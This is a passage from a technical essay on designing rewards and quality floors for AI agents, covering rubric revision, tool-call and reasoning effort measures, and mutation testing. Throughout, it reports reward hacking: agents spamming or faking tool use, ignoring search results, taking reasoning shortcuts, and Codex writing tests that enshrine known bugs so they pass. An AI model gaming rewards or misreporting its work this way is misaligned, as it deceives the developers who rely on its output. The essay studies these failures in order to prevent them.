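Another approach is to change the items as the policy learns to exploit them. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts with a good answer to each prompt, written by GPT-4.1. At each step, a judge compares this answer with the policy's highest-scoring one. If the policy's answer has met an item only superficially, the judge rewrites the item or adds a new one that forbids the trick, and breaking the new item reduces the reward to zero. If the judge finds no trick, it turns the most important difference between the two answers into a sharper item. Of the methods the paper compared, only *CARE*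 kept improving against the GPT-4.1 answers for all 300 training steps.

The judge can compare a response with the reference answer, so it doesn't have to recognise an unfamiliar trick unaided. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains models to research and answer complex questions, also adds rules against exploits as they appear. Li and colleagues warn that methods that only add items can produce long, conflicting rubrics that the judge applies less accurately.

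Fan and Yoon revise their rubrics between stages of training, and accept a new wording only if it brings the judge closer to reference judgements on separate cases. The judge gives each item three scores, for whether the answer satisfies the item, contains the required content, and is supported by the evidence. The item's final score is the lowest of the three, so a high score on one can't make up for a low score on another. Items that the policy often fails gain weight, but an optional item can never outweigh a required one of the same kind. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, was 6 to 20 points higher than with a fixed judge, and scores on HealthBench's hard questions rose by about 3. The method changes more than the weights, so these gains don't contradict the two studies in which reweighting alone failed.

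*RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty items before training, which suits a floor better because the measure then stays the same throughout training. If the items change during training, the developer can check the threshold by rescoring a few answers of known quality, like Li and colleagues' reference answers, after each revision. If a review that lawyers consider complete no longer passes, the threshold is too high.

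### A minimum for each group

All these methods change the score that training maximises. A developer can deal with compensation more directly by setting a quality floor, which is a separate minimum for each essential item or group.

Weights can't make every essential item mandatory when there are several. If an answer needs a total score of at least 0.75 to pass, it can omit any one item worth a quarter of the points or less. At most three items can each be worth more than a quarter, so with four essential items, an answer could always omit one and still pass.

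Separate floors don't have this limit. For the supply contract, the developer could set one floor for the liability clause, one for the renewal clause and one for the routine clauses, each with its own multiplier. Good coverage of the routine clauses doesn't lower the multiplier for liability, so the pressure to analyse clause 9 continues until the agent does it.

Grouping also affects where each floor should be. Suppose the liability group has four items: who bears the supplier's losses (the firm), whether there is a limit (no), what this could cost, and what to negotiate. As in the earlier worked example, the judge credits 95% of the items that a proper review meets and wrongly credits 80% of the items that a stock sentence fails to meet. If the judge's errors are independent, a proper review completes the group 81% of the time (0.95⁴) and a stock sentence 41% of the time (0.80⁴). A floor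 of 0.95 would therefore be impossible to meet. A floor of 0.80 would require the agent to analyse the clause properly in about 96% of contracts.

The wider gap makes the exact threshold matter less. Lowering the group's floor from 0.80 to 0.75 reduces the share of proper analyses from 96% to 84%, while lowering a single item's floor from 0.94 to 0.89 reduces that share from 93% to 60%. But much of this advantage disappears if the judge tends to be fooled on all four items together, so the developer should measure how often stock sentences complete the whole group.

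Each minimum still applies to an average, so simple liability clauses can make up for complicated ones. None of these studies trained an agent to save tokens while meeting separate minimums, so it is unknown how well the minimums work in practice.

The developer also has to choose the groups before anyone has read the contracts they will apply to. Liability and renewal are obvious choices, because most commercial contracts deal with them. But if the worst risk in a contract is an unusual warranty among the definitions, it will fall into the routine group, where a floor of 0.75 lets the agent skip a quarter of the clauses.

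## Measuring effort: tool calls, searches and reasoning

A rubric can't cover a risk that nobody has noticed, so a developer might instead require a minimum amount of work, such as opening all ten files, running three legal searches, or reasoning for at least 500 tokens. Measuring effort is appealing because the log already records every call, and a program can count them without a judge.

A missing log entry is good evidence that work did not happen. If the agent never opened the file for clause 9, it can't have reviewed the clause. But an opened file shows only that the text entered the agent's context. The agent may have ignored the text, and the file still counts toward any minimum number of files it must open.

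### Calls that achieve nothing

Training can quickly change how often an agent uses its tools without making it better at using them. *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) describes an agent that can operate a computer through the screen or by calling software tools directly. A bonus for using tools raised its tool use on spreadsheet tasks from 0.03 to 0.33 within 23 training steps, but its accuracy on other tasks stayed at its starting level. The log would have shown 98–100% of the calls running without an error, yet none of the 23 pattern-based find-and-replace calls did what the task needed, and neither did any of the 16 format conversions. The server reported success even when a search pattern matched nothing.

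*S1-VL* (2026), on a model that uses tools to reason about scientific images, describes a reward that failed in the opposite direction. The model got a perfect tool score for making no calls, so it stopped using tools. The revised reward gives a full score for one call, a lower score for two or more and zero for none, plus a bonus for making any call. This got the model to use tools again, but it is rewarded whether or not the call helps.

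A judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) notes that an agent can satisfy a criterion for repeated attempts to fix and retest its work by running the same test command several times. Its remedy is a set of programs that detect consecutive repeats, commands that do nothing and similar patterns. A matching step loses a point, and no step can gain one, so the agent can't earn reward from the check itself.

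This has happened in a widely used product, GPT-5.1. OpenAI found that a training bug had rewarded superficial use of the web tool, and the model learned to use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Proof-of-Use*, call this behaviour tool-call hacking. They define it as an agent earning high rewards through correctly formatted calls and correct answers even though its reasoning and actions don't causally depend on what the tools return. They studied research agents that gather information from several sources. When they retrained an existing agent, DeepResearcher, with a larger set of tools, 94.6% of its calls went to web search, which returns titles, links and short snippets, and 3.2% went to the browser, which reads the pages. The retrained agent scored lower than the original on five of seven question sets.

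A snippet can be enough to answer a trivia question, so heavy use of one tool doesn't prove that an agent ignores the results. Ma and colleagues found a more direct sign by replacing the tool results with the single word "content". DeepResearcher still wrote that it had found the information and went on to its next check. They describe this pattern as consistent and illustrate it with one reasoning step, but they don't give a rate.

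### Searching too much without being paid for it

Agents can make too many tool calls even when the calls aren't directly rewarded. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, calls this tool-call spamming. In one run, Verma rewarded a 4-billion-parameter search agent only for matching the known answer. The agent sent many redundant queries, some nearly identical, without becoming more accurate, and training eventually collapsed. Verma's explanation is that an extra search occasionally helps and rarely hurts, so the number of searches gradually rises unless they are penalised. A run that removed only the search penalty would have tested this more cleanly, but Verma paused it at around step 250.

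Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, measured the same drift. They rewarded a search agent only for correct answers, and by step 50 it searched on nearly every question. The share of its searches made after it already had enough evidence rose to about 50%. A high search count can therefore mean that the agent fails to stop when it should.

A fixed penalty for each search lowered accuracy, and training collapsed at around step 250 as the agent stopped making searches it needed.

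A fixed minimum number of searches, such as three legal searches, can become outdated during training as the agent learns to answer more questions without searching. Tang and colleagues' agent could answer 12.7% of questions without searching at step 100 and 24.3% at step 300. A requirement to open particular files, such as the supply contract, stays valid throughout training because a model can't learn the terms of a private document from its training data.

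### Paying for effort only when the answer is right

A developer can stop an agent from earning reward for pointless activity alone by making the effort reward depend on the answer. Nong, Wen and Liu (2026), in *LEXIHORIZON*, did this for an agent whose search engine was sensitive to wording. Such an agent may have to rephrase a good query many times before the right page appears, so there is a sound reason to encourage persistence. The bonus is:

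*bonus = min(0.005 × N, 0.15) × accuracy reward*

N is the number of tool calls. The accuracy reward is 0.9 for a fully correct answer, proportionally less for a partly correct one, and zero for a wrong one.

| Tool calls | Fully correct | Half correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.135 | 0.0675 | 0 |
| 60 | 0.135 | 0.0675 | 0 |

The bonus stops growing at 30 calls. Below that, redundant calls still increase the reward for a correct answer. Ten searches that each find something new earn 0.045, the same as one useful search and nine rewordings of it. A separate penalty deducts 0.05 for each repetition the system detects, which cancels the bonus from eleven calls, but an agent may be able to avoid the penalty by rewording its calls.

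The training algorithm magnifies these small amounts. It samples 16 attempts at each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all 16 answers are fully correct, but half the attempts used 10 calls and half used 20. The rewards differ by only 0.045, but after scaling, the attempts with 10 calls score −1 and those with 20 score +1. A group with eight wrong and eight correct answers, and equal numbers of calls, would produce the same scores. On questions it already answers reliably, the agent could therefore learn mainly to make more calls.

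Nong and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model, which improved from 51.1% to 59.8% on XBench, a benchmark of difficult searches, and by 2 to 4 points on two others. The model averaged 54.9 calls per question, far more than the 30 that earn a bonus. Nong and colleagues didn't train a version without the bonus, so its contribution is unknown. A version that had the same bonus but kept all old search results in its context made only 29.5 calls, so other parts of the design also affect the number of calls.

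*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) tested another bonus that an agent could earn only by using a tool and answering correctly. The share of runs with at least one tool call rose from about 20% to 100%, so whether the agent called a tool no longer depended on whether the question required one.

Verma first used a simple sum of rewards, with separate credit for a correct answer and for good behaviour, such as citing sources. By step 1,000, the training reward had reached about 0.50, but accuracy on separate questions had fallen from 26.8% to 19.9%. Verma then added a gate, which multiplies the behaviour terms by a factor that is zero for a completely wrong answer and rises smoothly as the answer improves. This stopped the agent from trading accuracy for behaviour points. But if an agent almost never answers correctly, the factor stays at zero and the agent learns nothing from the behaviour terms.

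A gate also needs a way to recognise a correct answer. For a new contract, it would rely on the same judge as the completeness floor, so an agent whose review fooled the judge would also get the effort bonus.

### Deciding which calls count

Singh, Singh and Moturi (2025), in *Fathom-DeepResearch*, used a judge to label every call as new or redundant. A search is new if it asks about something the agent hasn't looked up before. Reading a new page counts as exploration, and checking a claim on one further page counts as verification. Further checks of the same claim are redundant. Apart from a small amount for correct formatting, the reward is:

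- *correct answer: 1 − share of calls that are redundant, but never less than 0.5*
- *wrong answer: up to 0.2 for new searches, plus up to 0.2 for new page readings*

A correct answer with four redundant calls out of ten earns 0.6, while one with no redundant calls earns 1. LexiHorizon's bonus would be 0.045 in both cases. The methods also treat failure differently. Singh and colleagues give a wrong answer up to 0.4 for exploring, so that an agent can still learn from hard questions it gets wrong. A correct answer always earns at least 0.5, so exploring alone can't earn more than answering correctly.

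However, an agent can still game a reward based on the share of calls that aren't redundant. If four of its ten calls are redundant, adding ten searches on new but irrelevant subjects makes that four of twenty and raises the reward from 0.6 to 0.8. The added searches raise the reward because the label records whether a call was new and doesn't measure its usefulness.

The labels raised accuracy by 0.9 to 6.8 points on four search benchmarks compared with the ordinary reward. But the average response also grew from 5,500 to 14,500 tokens, so some of the gain may come from longer investigation. Developers who want a cheap agent may find the longer responses too expensive.

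Other methods estimate how many calls a task needs and penalise only the excess. *Synthesize and Reward* takes the number from a reference solution and allows some slack. Removing the penalty lowered the combined score on three benchmarks by about 9 points. Tang and colleagues use the fewest searches in any correct attempt at the same question, and apply the penalty only to fully correct answers. If the agent can often answer a question without searching, they penalise every search. Their larger model averaged 0.97 searches per question with 48.7% accuracy, while the most accurate competing method averaged 2.19 searches with 49.8%. However, if one attempt makes a lucky guess after a single search, the method treats every further search in the other attempts as waste.

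*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) asks a judge whether a competent model could have answered without the tool, and penalises the call if so. The judge sees the question, the type of tool and the input, but not the tool's output, so it can recognise that a maths problem doesn't need a web search but can't tell whether the agent used the results of a necessary search.

*TACO* (2026) gets closer to answering that question by making the agent answer once before the tool call and again after considering the result. A call earns positive credit only if it turns a wrong answer into a right one. The agent would earn credit for opening clause 9 if it had assumed the indemnity was mild. It would earn none for checking the eight routine clauses, because it would probably have called them routine anyway.

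### Testing whether the evidence mattered

A dependence test can distinguish a reading that confirmed a guess from one that the agent ignored, because only the first agent would have responded to a different result. Ma and colleagues built such a test into training:

1. Every tool returns its results as passages with unique identifiers.
2. The agent begins its next step by declaring whether the results were helpful and citing the passages it relied on. It loses reward if it declares them helpful without citing any, or cites an identifier that doesn't exist.
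3. The system picks one correctly cited step at random and records the probability that the model gave to the verdict "helpful".
4. If the agent declared the results helpful, the system replaces the cited passages with text on an unrelated subject. If the agent declared them unhelpful, the system replaces one passage with a lure, a plausible passage that a language model wrote to look relevant.
5. The system measures the probability of "helpful" again. The reward is the size of the fall after a swap or of the rise after a lure, and it is negative if the probability moves the wrong way.

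For example, if swapping the passages lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.2, the agent earns 0.7. If the probability falls only to 0.85, it earns 0.05. The test adds little computation because the model only has to process the altered passages and produce its verdict again.

This reward makes up a third of the total. Another third is for valid citations, and the rest is for the answer. Early in training, the answer reward depends mostly on whether a judge finds that the cited passages support the answer. As accuracy improves, it depends more on whether the answer is correct.

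The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on two sets of questions that require several facts, then tested it on those and five others. A judge marked an average of 67.4% of its answers as correct, compared with 60.2% for the version of DeepResearcher with the same general tools. When the researchers added an irrelevant tool, their model's accuracy on a set of biomedical questions fell from 45.6% to 43.9%, while the original DeepResearcher's fell from 38.9% to 31.8%.

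These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the dependence test, because the new model also trained on examples written by GPT-5 before reinforcement learning and received citation and answer-support rewards. The examples can't explain the whole gain, since a model trained only on them averaged 41.9%, but the rewards could. In the ablations, testing two steps per run instead of one made training steadier and raised the final result, which suggests that the test contributes. Without the answer-support reward, training often collapsed. Keeping the mix of answer rewards fixed slowed early learning and lowered the final result.

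An agent could probably learn to appear sensitive to the passages without reasoning from them, because the reward measures a verdict about helpfulness rather than the agent's conclusion. The unrelated passages and the lures both differ from the originals in how relevant they look, so an agent could pass by recognising whether a passage is on topic and still reason from memory. Rewarding larger swings in the verdict also encourages exaggerated confidence. Because the lures don't have to be true, the agent can earn reward for becoming more confident in a false passage.

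The answer-support reward makes this harder but doesn't rule it out. An agent that has already decided on an answer can look for a passage that agrees with it and cite that passage.

A stricter test would keep the subject the same and change a fact that matters. In a copy of the supply contract, the developer could cap the liability in clause 9 at £10,000 and rerun the agent. A review based on the clause should now report the cap. If the agent calls the clause standard in both versions, its review probably didn't depend on the clause, even if the agent declared the passage helpful each time. The result is fairly easy to interpret here because the model can't know the real terms in advance, whereas on a trivia question, an agent with good general knowledge might rightly reject the altered fact. If the developer uses this test only for evaluation, training gives the agent no direct incentive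 to game it.

### Reasoning as an effort floor

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers sometimes count that text as effort. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use tools safely and found that a policy might skip its reasoning as a shortcut to meeting the safety requirements. They therefore deduct 0.6, but only if the reasoning in the final response is empty. This discourages blank reasoning, but the single word "okay" would be enough to avoid the deduction.

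Requiring a minimum length of reasoning would be only slightly better. *Performative Thinking?* (2025) tested models on mazes and found that the length of their reasoning correlated with the maze's difficulty when the maze resembled those in the training data, but not on less familiar kinds. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) estimated how much each step of mathematical reasoning affected the answer. Only a small share of the steps had a real causal effect, and they were mixed in with the rest. The method is approximate and may miss some ways in which a step matters, but a developer can't assume that 500 tokens of reasoning are all useful work.

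Extra reasoning can also take different forms. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) compared agents at several reasoning-effort settings. On τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, higher settings produced more tokens but hardly any more turns. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix software bugs, they produced more of both. A minimum number of turns would miss the extra reasoning on τ²-bench, and neither token counts nor turn counts would show whether the extra reasoning was useful.

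*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) proposes measuring the shortest opening portion of the reasoning from which the model can already give the correct answer, rather than the reasoning's total length. Anything after that portion is redundant or even harmful. A language model computes each token through a series of layers, and *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) measures the share of tokens whose prediction keeps changing until the deeper layers. This measure is harder to inflate with filler than a word count, but it requires access to the model's internals. It also doesn't show whether the computation concerned the contract or merely the phrasing of a caveat.

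*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRACE, a method that detects shortcuts by measuring reasoning effort. TRACE cuts off the model's written reasoning at several points, forces it to answer each time, and plots the average reward against the share of the reasoning completed. The score is the area under that curve. If a model can earn the reward only after 80% of its reasoning, the area is about 0.2. If it can do so after 10%, the area is about 0.9, which suggests that most of the reasoning did not contribute to the answer.

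They tested this by planting shortcuts. In one mathematics task, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as a problem number. They identified cheating responses by supplying a wrong number and checking whether the model then failed. During training, reasoning length changed in much the same way for cheating and honest models, so it did not help detect cheating. On a 3-billion-parameter model, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0 at detecting cheating in mathematics, compared with about 0.7 for a much larger model that read the reasoning. In programming, the scores were about 0.6 and below 0.1.

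TRACE has several weaknesses as a measure for an effort floor. A model that tends to keep writing after it has solved an easy problem also gets a high score. It works poorly when a model can guess the answer, as with multiple-choice questions. Wang and colleagues expect that penalising high scores during training would teach a model to delay the sign of cheating until the end of its reasoning, although they didn't test this.

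TRACE is also harder to apply to agents trained to save tokens. It compares the effort a model needed with the amount it wrote, so it is suited to catching models that take a shortcut but still write long reasoning. An agent that guesses in two sentences leaves little text to cut. One of the cheating programming models wrote no reasoning, so the researchers had to leave it out of the comparison.

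A developer could still apply the idea to the agent's actions by stopping it after it has read only the table of contents and asking for a verdict on every clause. Early verdicts of "routine" on the eight harmless clauses would mean little, because a good guess and a careful reading would produce the same answer. Clause 9 is more informative. If the agent calls it routine from the heading, and still does after opening the file and finding unlimited liability, the reading did not affect its verdict.

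## Measuring software testing: code coverage and inserted bugs

Changing a clause and rerunning the contract agent shows whether its verdict depended on that clause. Software engineers judge tests in much the same way, but far more exactly, because a test is a program that a computer can rerun on altered code.

A software test runs part of a program and checks the result with assertions, statements that must be true for the test to pass, such as "the total is 12". Developers often have coding agents write tests, and an obvious minimum standard to set for them is line coverage, the share of the program's lines that run during the tests. Tools can measure this automatically, but a line counts as covered as soon as it runs, even if no assertion checks what it did.

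Mutation testing measures whether a program's tests would detect a bug. A tool makes many copies of the program, each with one small deliberate bug, and runs the tests on each copy. In the standard terms, given in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* (2026), each altered copy is a mutant. The tests "kill" a mutant if their results differ from those on the original program, and otherwise the mutant survives. The mutation score is the share of mutants killed.

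### A five-line example

Suppose the firm with the supply contract has a small function that works out how many more years it is committed to, given how many days' notice it gave:

```python
def extra_years(days_notice):
    required = 90
    if days_notice >= required:
        return 0
    return 2
```

A tool inserts five bugs, one at a time. It changes 90 to 91, `>=` to `>`, `>=` to `<`, the returned 0 to 1, and the returned 2 to 3.

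| What the tests assert | Line coverage | Inserted bugs caught |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days and 30 days each return something | 100% | 0 of 5 |
| 120 days returns 0, and 30 days returns 2 | 100% | 3 of 5 |
| 90 days returns 0, and 89 days returns 2 | 100% | 5 of 5 |

The tests in the top row run every line, but no assertion fails because every mutant also returns something. The tests in the middle row miss the changes to 91 and `>`, which change the result only when the firm gives exactly 90 days' notice. The tests in the bottom row check both sides of the deadline.

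In the terms of the earlier worked example, line coverage has a false-credit rate of 100%, so an agent can meet any coverage threshold without checking anything.

Requiring more assertions wouldn't help much, since an agent could repeatedly assert that the function returns something. *Testing with AI Agents* (Yoshimoto, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) compared tests in nine open-source projects and found a median of two assertions in agent-written tests and one in human-written ones. It left mutation testing to future work, so its results don't show whether the extra assertions catch more bugs.

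### Many tests, weak assertions

*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 tasks that involved writing tests for real software projects. It ran each agent's tests on the working code, then replaced the code under test with a placeholder that does nothing and ran the tests again. The tests had to pass the first time and fail the second. A judge also used a rubric to check that the tests covered everything the task asked for. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.4, succeeded on 44% of the tasks.

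In one task, GPT-5.4 tested a function that processes incoming email. It used a mailbox whose messages had already been read, and asserted that the function returned 0, that a count of calls stayed at 0, and that the mailbox still held two messages. All three assertions still held when the researchers replaced the whole function body with "return 0". The reference tests used mailboxes in which the function should make a visible change, such as deleting two of three messages.

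A good set of tests might check that the function leaves old messages alone, but this check passes whether the function works or is missing. Raghavendra and colleagues repeatedly found this pattern in the failures of top models, which wrote comprehensive tests with weak assertions. Better models tended to write fewer, more precise tests.

Raghavendra and colleagues call their placeholder test a mutation check, but passing it is much easier than reaching a high mutation score. If the placeholder returns nothing, the tests in the top row of the example fail, as the check requires, even though they catch none of the five bugs.

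### Coverage and bugs caught in 240 projects

Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026), in *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects in Python, C++ and Rust and had three agents write new ones. The instructions prohibited tests that assert nothing. These are averages across projects:

| Measure | Claude Code (Opus 5) | Cursor (Grok 4.6) | Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | Human tests |
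|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | 92.6% | 91.3% | 87.3% | 76.2% |
| Mutation score | 81.8% | 77.6% | 72.4% | 62.5% |
| Vacuous-test rate | 13.5% | 12.3% | 8.1% | 10.7% |
| Inserted bugs caught per test | 0.33 | 0.48 | 1.59 | 8.40 |
| Tests written | 299 | 162 | 47 | 263 |

Line coverage counts only lines that passing tests run. The mutation score uses a sample of at most 120 inserted bugs per project. The vacuous-test rate is the share of tests that still pass after do-nothing placeholders replace the project's functions. Bugs caught per test is the number of inserted bugs the whole test suite catches, divided by the number of tests.

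The agents' tests covered more lines than the human tests and also caught more bugs, so the extra coverage reflected some real testing. But for every test author, coverage was 11 to 15 points higher than the mutation score, which is the percentage of inserted bugs that the tests caught. On projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines, Codex's tests averaged 75.5% coverage but caught only 54.6% of the bugs. That average would meet a 75% coverage minimum, even though the tests missed nearly half of the bugs.

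Human tests catch about 25 times as many inserted bugs per test as Claude Code's, but this ratio isn't a reliable measure of their relative quality. Each project has at most 120 inserted bugs, so a set of 500 tests can't average more than 0.24 bugs per test even if it catches all of them. The human average also depends heavily on C++, where it is 21.28, compared with 1.41 for Python and 2.51 for Rust. Requiring a minimum number of bugs caught per test would mainly encourage agents to merge many checks into a few huge tests, which make it harder to find the cause of a failure.

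The vacuous-test rate can also include good tests. For example, a test that an empty list produces an empty result is good, but it passes on a placeholder that returns an empty result. Pasternak and colleagues' placeholders could return such default values in C++ and Rust but always returned nothing in Python, which may partly explain why the rates were higher in those two languages. The agents' average rate was about the same as the human rate, so these figures aren't evidence that agents were padding their work with fake tests.

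Low coverage is still a useful warning, since a test can't catch a bug in a line it never runs. Pasternak and colleagues examined 675 Codex runs and found no attempt to measure coverage in 55.7% of them. They wrote a new prompt that told the agent to look for untested code in a coverage report and to work out expected results independently of the program's output. On 41 projects, coverage rose from 92.2% to 96.4% and the mutation score from 70.0% to 73.6%. They ran the new prompt only once per project, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

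### Tests that nobody required

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied tests that agents added while fixing reported problems in Python projects. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses its own tests and grades only the fix. The agents still edited test files in 81.5% of their successful fixes.

The researchers inserted 1,962 bugs into the agents' code across 271 tasks. The tests the agents added caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's tests. The agents' tests also caught 22.7% of the bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. The existing tests are a weak comparison because people wrote them before the fix. The results cover only successful fixes, and agents that fail at a task may write worse tests for it.

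The agents earned no credit for these tests, so they had no reason to fake them during the benchmark. The 68.1% figure is therefore a useful indication of what agents write when no minimum is required. It doesn't show what they would write if they were rewarded for meeting a minimum number of tests or level of coverage.

A simpler check is whether a new test fails on the old code and passes on the fixed code, which shows that it detects the problem it was written for. Only 8.7% of the runs that edited tests had a record of this. A developer can run this check afterwards by undoing the fix and rerunning the test.

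### Mocks that misrepresent the real component

Tests of payment software shouldn't charge a real card, so developers replace the bank's system with a mock, a stand-in that gives preset responses. If the mock behaves differently from the real system, the tests can pass while the software fails in use.

*Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what a good mock can catch. A function should retry a payment only if the bank's system times out. In the test, the mock times out on the first call and approves the payment on the second. A correct function then stops, but a faulty one requests authorisation a third time. Both report success, so an assertion about the result misses the fault, but an assertion that the function calls the bank exactly twice catches it.

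The researchers removed the mocks and the assertions about calls from 165 sets of tests and had the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro write replacements, both alone and within three coding agents that could run the tests and revise their work. On Java, the share of tests that passed rose from 44.1% for the model alone to an average of 81.0% for the agents, but the F1 score for how well the assertions about calls matched the reference versions fell from 0.70 to 0.62. On Python, the pass rate was about 86% either way, but the F1 score for the mocks' responses fell from 0.64 to 0.49 with the agents.

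Some of this decline has innocent explanations. A mock can differ from the reference and still be reasonable, and agents that ran out of time sometimes delivered nothing. But a smaller share of what the agents did deliver matched the reference, so missing work can't explain the whole decline. The setup also saved an agent's version only once every test passed, which selects for mocks that make the tests pass, whether or not they behave like the real component. The agents' higher pass rates did not consistently come with better detection of faulty calls.

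### Gaming or only weak testing

*The Verification Horizon* (2026) separates two ways in which wrong code can pass a set of tests. The tests may be too weak to catch the error, or the agent may exploit a leak, for example by finding the official fix online. Similarly, a weak test written by an agent is evidence of gaming only if there is reason to think that pressure to meet a requirement made it weak.

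By that standard, the "return 0" case, the vacuous tests and the surviving mutants show only weak testing. Human tests have the same faults, often at similar rates. The unfaithful mocks are harder to classify. The agents revised them under pressure to make the tests pass, but the agents also didn't have the real components' code and may have guessed wrongly.

The clearest signs of gaming are in Pasternak and colleagues' records of Codex's reasoning. Codex had to finish with a full set of passing tests and was not allowed to change the program. In one run, it noticed that a function calculated a circle's area as 2πr² instead of πr², but its final test still required an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2, instead of the correct 4π. In another run, it wrote a test that required a specific error message when inputs were missing. The program instead crashed later with an unrelated error, and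 Codex changed the test to require that error.

In both cases, the agent met the requirement for passing tests by producing tests that passed despite faulty behaviour they should have exposed. Pasternak and colleagues found evidence of such failures in 75 of the 675 runs, or 11.1%. They also cite earlier work in which models emptied tests to make them pass. However, the instructions made honesty difficult, because a correct test of the circle's area would have failed. A developer could avoid this conflict by accepting a failing test if the agent explains which bug it reveals.

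None of these studies trained an agent to reach a minimum coverage or mutation score, which would probably increase the pressure to game these metrics. According to the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), developers already reward test-writing models based on which programs pass or fail their tests, but they use coverage as a reward mainly for fuzzing (feeding a program unusual inputs to find crashes).

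Better tests also don't necessarily stop agents from gaming them when writing code. *SpecBench* (2026) compares how agents' programs score on tests the agents can see and on hidden tests. Making the visible tests about as demanding as the hidden ones had mixed effects. The gap between the two scores barely changed on several tasks, and it grew by 25 percentage points on one that involved writing a C compiler. The researchers conclude that richer tests help when an agent can solve the task but lacks feedback, and can backfire when the task is too hard for it.

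### What a mutation score can miss

Some inserted bugs don't change what the program does. For example, a function that finds the largest number in a list may replace its current answer whenever it reaches a bigger number. If a tool changes "bigger than" to "at least as big as", the function also replaces its answer when it reaches an equal number, but the result is the same. No test of the function's output can catch this bug, so a score of 100% may be impossible. Somebody has to identify such bugs and exclude them from the score, or set the threshold low enough to allow for them.

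Mutation testing also takes a lot of computing time, because the computer has to rerun the tests for every inserted bug. Goel and colleagues' tool could have produced 96,790 mutants from the agents' fixes, but they tested only about 2% of that number. Small samples give imprecise scores. If a set of tests would catch 75% of all possible bugs, its score on a random sample of 120 will usually fall between about 67% and 83%. Whether a single project meets a minimum score of 80% would therefore depend partly on luck.

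An agent could also learn to catch only the kinds of bugs that the tool inserts. Standard tools follow simple rules, such as swapping plus and minus signs, and *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation* notes that the resulting bugs often lack the variety of real ones. Language models can write more realistic bugs. A developer could also reserve some kinds of bugs for evaluation, like held-out criteria in a rubric.

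More crudely, an agent could write a test that compares the program's source code with a saved copy. The test would fail on every mutant and earn a perfect mutation score without checking any behaviour. A developer can expose it by making a change that doesn't affect behaviour, such as renaming a variable inside a function. Tests that check behaviour will still pass, but the comparison will fail.

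The most serious limitation is that a tool can only insert bugs into code that exists. If the supply contract requires notice in writing but `extra_years` never checks for it, no mutant will reveal the omission. An agent's tests can also repeat a mistake in the code. If the programmer typed 30 instead of 90, an agent could read the code and write tests asserting that 30 days' notice returns 0 and 29 returns 2. Those tests would catch all five kinds of inserted bug while confirming the wrong deadline.

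To find such errors, the developer has to start from the requirements. In *Lolbench*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for a benchmark in which agents implement written proposals for large software systems. They created wrong solutions by removing a required capability, changing a required value or condition, or altering the required structure or order of steps. They then added tests to catch the wrong solutions that the original tests missed. A developer could judge an agent's tests the same way, using at least one wrong version of the program for each requirement. This method requires a correct version to start from, and it can't reveal a requirement that nobody wrote down.

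### Inserting errors into a contract

For the contract agent, the equivalent of a mutant is a copy of the contract with one harmful change. For example, the developer could alter a routine payment clause so that the supplier can raise prices without notice. The share of altered copies in which the agent reports the new risk is then a kind of mutation score. A review with a stock sentence under every heading would score zero, even though it covers all ten clauses.

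A review should count as catching a change only if it identifies that specific change. Otherwise, stock caveats would count as catching every change. The warning also shouldn't appear in the review of the unaltered contract, just as software tests have to pass on the original program. The developer can also reword a clause without changing its meaning, which shouldn't change the agent's conclusion.

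The method is less exact for prose. A computer can rerun finished tests on altered code, but a finished review can't be rerun, so the agent has to review each altered contract from scratch. The result therefore measures how carefully the agent usually works, and doesn't show whether it read clause 9 in the review that the firm received. Ten altered contracts with three attempts at each require thirty reviews, which is practical for an occasional evaluation but expensive at every step of training. A person or a judge also has to decide whether each review reports the change, and can make mistakes. (Planting errors in written answers to see whether a judge notices them tests the judge instead.)

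Inserted errors can also be too easy to find. A clause that allows unlimited price rises may stand out in an otherwise mild contract, and an agent trained on such changes may learn to look only for them. Deleting clauses is also useful. If the developer removes the clause that lets the firm end the contract when the supplier fails to deliver, no remaining sentence is wrong, so the agent has to notice that a protection is missing.

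## Trying to cheat the measure before training on it

Much as a developer can test an agent by inserting errors into a contract, they can test the measure by changing a review in a known way and checking whether its score changes as it should. This takes a judge, a rubric and some ordinary reviews, but no training, so the developer can find out whether a proposed floor gives credit for stock sentences before paying for a training run.

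### Editing answers one change at a time

The basic test has four steps:

1. Collect the untrained model's answers to a few hundred requests.
2. Make several edited copies of each answer, with one kind of change in each copy.
3. Make one more copy that rewords the answer without changing its meaning.
4. Score every copy with the judge and rubric that training will use, and average the change in score for each kind of edit.

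The reworded copies measure noise. If they move the average score by one point, a one-point change from any other edit means little. For the contract review, the edits could look like this:

| Edit | Example | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Name an item without analysing it | "Clause 9 deals with indemnity." | Stay level |
| Restate the requirement | "This review covers all ten clauses." | Stay level |
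| Add boilerplate | "The parties should seek professional advice." | Stay level |
| Add a needless step | "Commission a full audit of the supplier." | Stay level or fall |
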